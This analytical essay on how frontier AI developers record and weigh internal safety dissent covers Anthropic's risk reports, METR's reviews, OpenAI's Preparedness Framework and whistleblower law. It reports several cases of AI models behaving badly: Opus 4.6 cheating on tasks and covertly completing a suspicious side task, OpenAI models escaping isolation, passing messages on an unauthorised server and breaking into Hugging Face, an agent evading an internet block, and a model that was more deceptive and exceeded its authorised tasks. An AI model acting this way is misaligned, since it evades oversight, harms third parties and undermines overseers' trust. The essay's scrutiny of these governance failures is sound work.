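The first two rows come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its main objection was to the tests of whether Opus 4.6 has harmful goals. A model may behave better when it recognises an artificial test, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how much this affected the results. METR had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. None of this was sabotage, but it suggested that other problems might remain undetected.

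METR's second objection was that the report relied on the survey and so gave little evidence of the limits of what the model could do. METR thought it was still possible to design tests that would show those limits.

Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers removed an objection. Others changed METR's view in ways that readers of Anthropic's report could not have followed. In one test, Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. Anthropic told METR that the test was flawed and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

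The company also revised the sabotage report, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. It did not withdraw its objections to the tests for harmful goals or to the phrase "0 of 16". METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the earlier one, so readers still have a record of what was wrong before the company fixed it, which they would not have from a committee that settles its disputes before publication.

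### Agreement that came after the release

METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but a summary that recorded only this would leave out what the agreement depended on. METR wrote of the section on automated research that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Its agreement about sabotage also depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

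Anthropic decided to release the model before any evidence from public use existed, so METR's conclusion is a reason to believe that the decision turned out well, but not that the company had enough evidence at the time. Public use is also better evidence about whether Opus 4.6 can automate a whole field of research than about whether it is capable of sabotage. Some user would probably have noticed and reported the ability to automate research, whereas a model capable of sabotage would try to hide it.

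The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, without METR's access. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers about later models. In late October, his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) again described METR as questioning a risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

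Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. Under a nondisclosure agreement, the company checked each review for sensitive information and could have vetoed publication. It used neither power against the review of automated research. In the sabotage review, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR was always free to say that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders would have noticed if a review had never appeared. The reviewers of the 2025 pilot had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and did not think their methods would work against a developer that tried to game the process.

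Under its current policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers more freedom. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. However, Anthropic has to commission a review on its own initiative only if a report covers a model it believes has crossed the research-automation threshold and the public version of the report omits information essential for judging the risk.

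Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not demanded one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so for the next report.

### What outsiders can and cannot learn

For one disagreement, the system card and METR's reviews together show how many employees dissented, what they were asked, and what happened to their answers. The documents don't give the five dissenters' reasons in their own words or show whether they knew more about the model than the other 11. The views of five people who had used Opus 4.6 for weeks would deserve more weight than those of 11 who had barely tried it.

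She can learn much less about objections to a Risk Report as a whole. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish how many employees criticised a draft, whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed, or how the board and the trust judged the feedback. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that Risk Reports add transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

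Readers learn little when Anthropic publishes no staff objections to a report. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that someone on the staff objected, and a 90% chance that any objection would stay inside the company. If she then sees none in print, her estimate of the chance that someone objected should fall only to about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95).

Employees are in a better position to notice a missing objection. Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 of them, and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Until July the policy promised the full report to everyone with regular clearance, but the company narrowed the rule because, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee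 whose criticism the company left out can therefore raise it publicly, though she may not reveal confidential details and would have to accept the attention that criticising her employer brings.

About once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. This reviewer could confirm that staff feedback reached the board, but the review covers only compliance with the procedures, so the reviewer need not report what the feedback was or assess whether the criticisms were valid.

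## OpenAI: the safety advisory group, departures and the law on whistleblowers

Anthropic's policy requires the company to ask its staff for criticism of a Risk Report. OpenAI relies instead on a standing committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Its members can disagree, as the dam inspectors did, so it matters whether the decision-maker hears the minority's view.

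### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical".

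Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. It sends its recommendation and reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision.

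The framework has no rule on minority opinions. It describes no vote, and the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If the group had nine members, the chief executive could receive the same recommendation whether all nine supported it or the chair had sided with four members against the other four. The framework doesn't require the chair to describe the split, though a conscientious chair might.

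The members also depend on the OpenAI leadership they advise, which appoints them for one-year terms, chooses the chair and may decide without consulting the group. A member who dissents needs the leadership to reappoint her, whereas a professor who dissents on a National Academies committee still has her university job afterwards. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework doesn't name the members, so outsiders can't judge their expertise.

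One of OpenAI's practices gives doubts more weight than these rules suggest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. A dissenter then has to show only that the model might have crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, an employee who put the chance at 40% counted as a "no".

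OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. A dissenter's worry could appear among those conditions, but readers would not learn that somebody thought the condition already applied.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. The chair already had the same power under that version, which also lacked a rule on minority opinions, but the board received more information.

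| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the advisory group? | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What does the group receive? | A monthly report on risks, and individual cases | A Capabilities Report and, where needed, a Safeguards Report |
| Must anyone present contrary evidence? | Yes, when proposing a change to the framework | No explicit rule |
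| What does the board see? | The monthly report and a copy of each case, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports it requests |
| What can other employees see? | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits for sensitive information |
| Can the board reverse a decision? | Yes | Yes |

The change in what the board sees matters most for dissent, because a director has to suspect a dispute before she can ask for the documents about it. The newer version is better in one respect, since it commits the company to documenting the group's reasoning as well as its decision.

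The board now acts mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was originally a member, but *Obsolete* reports that he had left by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can therefore review Altman's decisions without him present.

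The board could still find it difficult to use its power to overrule the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. This showed that the formal power may be of little use when the staff support the chief executive, although the dispute was not about a recommendation from the advisory group.

### How disagreement became public in 2024

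The public learned of the most serious disagreements at OpenAI when employees left. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led a team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

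Leike had the right expertise and gave up a senior job, both good reasons to take him seriously. Readers learned from his posts that he disagreed, but the posts did not identify a release he had opposed or a risk estimate he disputed, so readers could not judge whether he was right. By contrast, Greene and Keller, the dissenters on the fuel economy committee, had given readers a regression to check.

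Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign the company's departure agreement. Vox reported in May that this agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that they had agreed not to. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his was worth about $1.7 million. His willingness to lose it is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been mistaken about the risk.

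Altman said that he had not known about the threat to employees' equity and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave the company the power to carry it out. Later that month OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Until then, outsiders could not treat former staff's silence as agreement with the company, since many had promised to stay silent and could not disclose that promise.

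On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had ties to OpenAI and two to Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

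- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

None of these would require a company to publish a minority view alongside its decision. They would make it safer for an employee to speak up, but she would still have to decide to do so, and readers of a system card might not learn what she said.

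Another dispute became public in July 2024, when the Washington Post reported, mainly from unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful. This was an early test of the 2023 framework. OpenAI had not published a record of what the testers advised, so outsiders had to choose between anonymous accounts and a company denial.

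### The policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the current version, dated 12 January, OpenAI (2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", a category that includes weak safeguards and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework. It encourages staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team, openly or through an anonymous line.

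The Compliance team then checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, it may close the matter. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI stresses that this review is not a formal investigation. It does investigate misconduct, and aims to update the person who reported it within 30 days.

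This procedure could help if a manager has kept a test result from the people who needed it. It is less useful to a member of the advisory group who has made her case and lost, because the right people have already heard her. OpenAI tells staff in that position that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is often true, but a chief executive might still want to know that one of his experts thinks a model is unsafe. The Compliance team tracks each concern, but the policy doesn't require the company to send its record of them to the board or publish it.

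OpenAI forbids retaliation and tells staff that they may go to outside authorities without notifying the company. However, AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, warns that employees usually can't enforce such policies in court. It cites research in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because the figure also depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95% do, for example, then a 90% share of the cases would be less than their share of all whistleblowers.

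### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a model had been using one of the company's servers as an unauthorised message board since May. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The server failed on 4 July, the security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the failure did not know about the message board or understand how important the messages were. By 11 July, the models were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

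OpenAI describes an observation that failed to reach the right people rather than a dissent that somebody overruled. Its account of the May observation doesn't say whether the team raised an alarm. Requiring the advisory group to record minority opinions might not have helped. The model mainly responsible was for research, not release, and the framework applies mostly to planned releases and important internal agents, so the group may never have discussed it. OpenAI hasn't said this; it is an inference from the rules.

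Outsiders disagreed with the company about what the incident meant. One expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework the models had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The definition was open to argument because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold and said that the board's committee was overseeing a review. The answer mattered because under the 2025 framework the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. The members of the advisory group could have been as divided as the outsiders without the public knowing.

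### The training pauses

On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI continued some work on Astra under the strictest security rules but postponed much of it until safer systems were available.

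The statement doesn't mention any internal disagreement. Some employees probably had objections, since OpenAI admits that the new security rules caused "great cost and delays", and others may have wanted the company to stop all work on Astra, but these are guesses that the documents don't support. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which gave it a chance to add a rule on minority opinions.

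The statement also made the safety, security and research teams jointly responsible for responding to the most serious alerts. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a later incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. A record of the teams' discussions could show whether they disagreed about what to do, needed time to check, or received an alert of lower priority.

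### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The newspaper also reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests.

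Jain called the decision a trade-off, and Mint adds that the new model was less prone to giving up on difficult tasks. So there was a case for releasing it, which a colleague may have made, but neither article identifies anyone who did or reports what the advisory group recommended. If there were dissenters this time, they may have wanted less caution.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major release, but makes no such promise for a model it holds back. Outsiders may therefore learn less about its decisions to hold models back than about its releases, even though the arguments against a release would help them judge the next model.

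### Who may report what to whom

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects some employees who warn about dangers even if nobody has broken a law, the gap the 2024 letter had identified. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

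The EU has a general directive on whistleblowers, which its AI Act applies to breaches of the act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds commitments for companies that sign it.

| Rule | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
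| EU directive | Current and former employees, applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| EU code of practice | People with information from their work for the company | Serious risks from its models | Public authorities |
| OpenAI's policy | Everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors | Any safety concern raised in good faith, or misconduct | Managers, Compliance, the anonymous line or outside authorities |

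SB 53's main protection for whistleblowers does not cover an engineer who finds a danger in a model but whose job does not include managing such risks. An older California law protects employees in general who report violations of the law, but it doesn't help her if the danger breaks no law.

The EU directive protects someone who goes to the press only in certain situations, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities failed to act in time. The code of practice goes further on internal debate. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and surveying them anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns. Because these are only examples, a company could follow the code without conducting a survey.

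### A right to speak and a duty to record

These laws limit what a company may do to someone who speaks up. A duty to record dissent would require the company to write down a dissenter's view, whether or not she was willing to accuse anyone. In a hypothetical case, a member of an advisory group thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, while her colleagues put it at 1%. The company releases the model. Nobody has broken a rule, and she can't be sure that a 10% chance counts as a "specific and substantial danger". Even if the law protects her, the attorney general has no duty to pass her view on to the chief executive or the public.

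Under the National Academies' rule, the same expert could write an appendix explaining her 10%, and readers would see it along with the majority's conclusion. She would not have to accuse her colleagues of behaving badly. Whistleblower law suits most scientific disagreements poorly because it treats them as accusations.

The closest SB 53 comes to a duty to record dissent is in its rules for large developers. They must provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These requirements are firmer than OpenAI's promise to pass on safety concerns "as appropriate". But a report may reach the directors three months later, after the release it concerned, and the channel is only for dangers and breaches that the act covers.

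The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule by falsely claiming its experts were unanimous, but probably not by publishing only the majority's conclusion.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers' published frameworks from 2025 have the same gap. Google DeepMind sends its plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal governance bodies for approval. Meta gathers the views of internal and external researchers, and senior decision-makers then review their conclusions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes individual employees responsible for particular risks. None of the three promises to forward a minority opinion with a recommendation or to publish one.

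SB 53 applies to Google, xAI and Meta as well as to OpenAI. In Europe, Google signed the whole code of practice, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the passage on risk culture. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act and the whistleblower directive still bind it. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a 1998 law protects workers who report dangers to health and safety, even if no law has been broken.

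xAI states in its framework that employees have whistleblower protections if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. An expert who merely thinks that her colleagues have underestimated a risk would rarely be able to call it imminent.

At Meta, too, the public learned what the company's researchers had found only after an employee leaked documents. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and the US securities regulator thousands of pages of internal files, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. She had taken a considerable legal risk by copying the files before she left. Unlike Leike's posts, they contained the researchers' own findings, so outsiders could examine the evidence.
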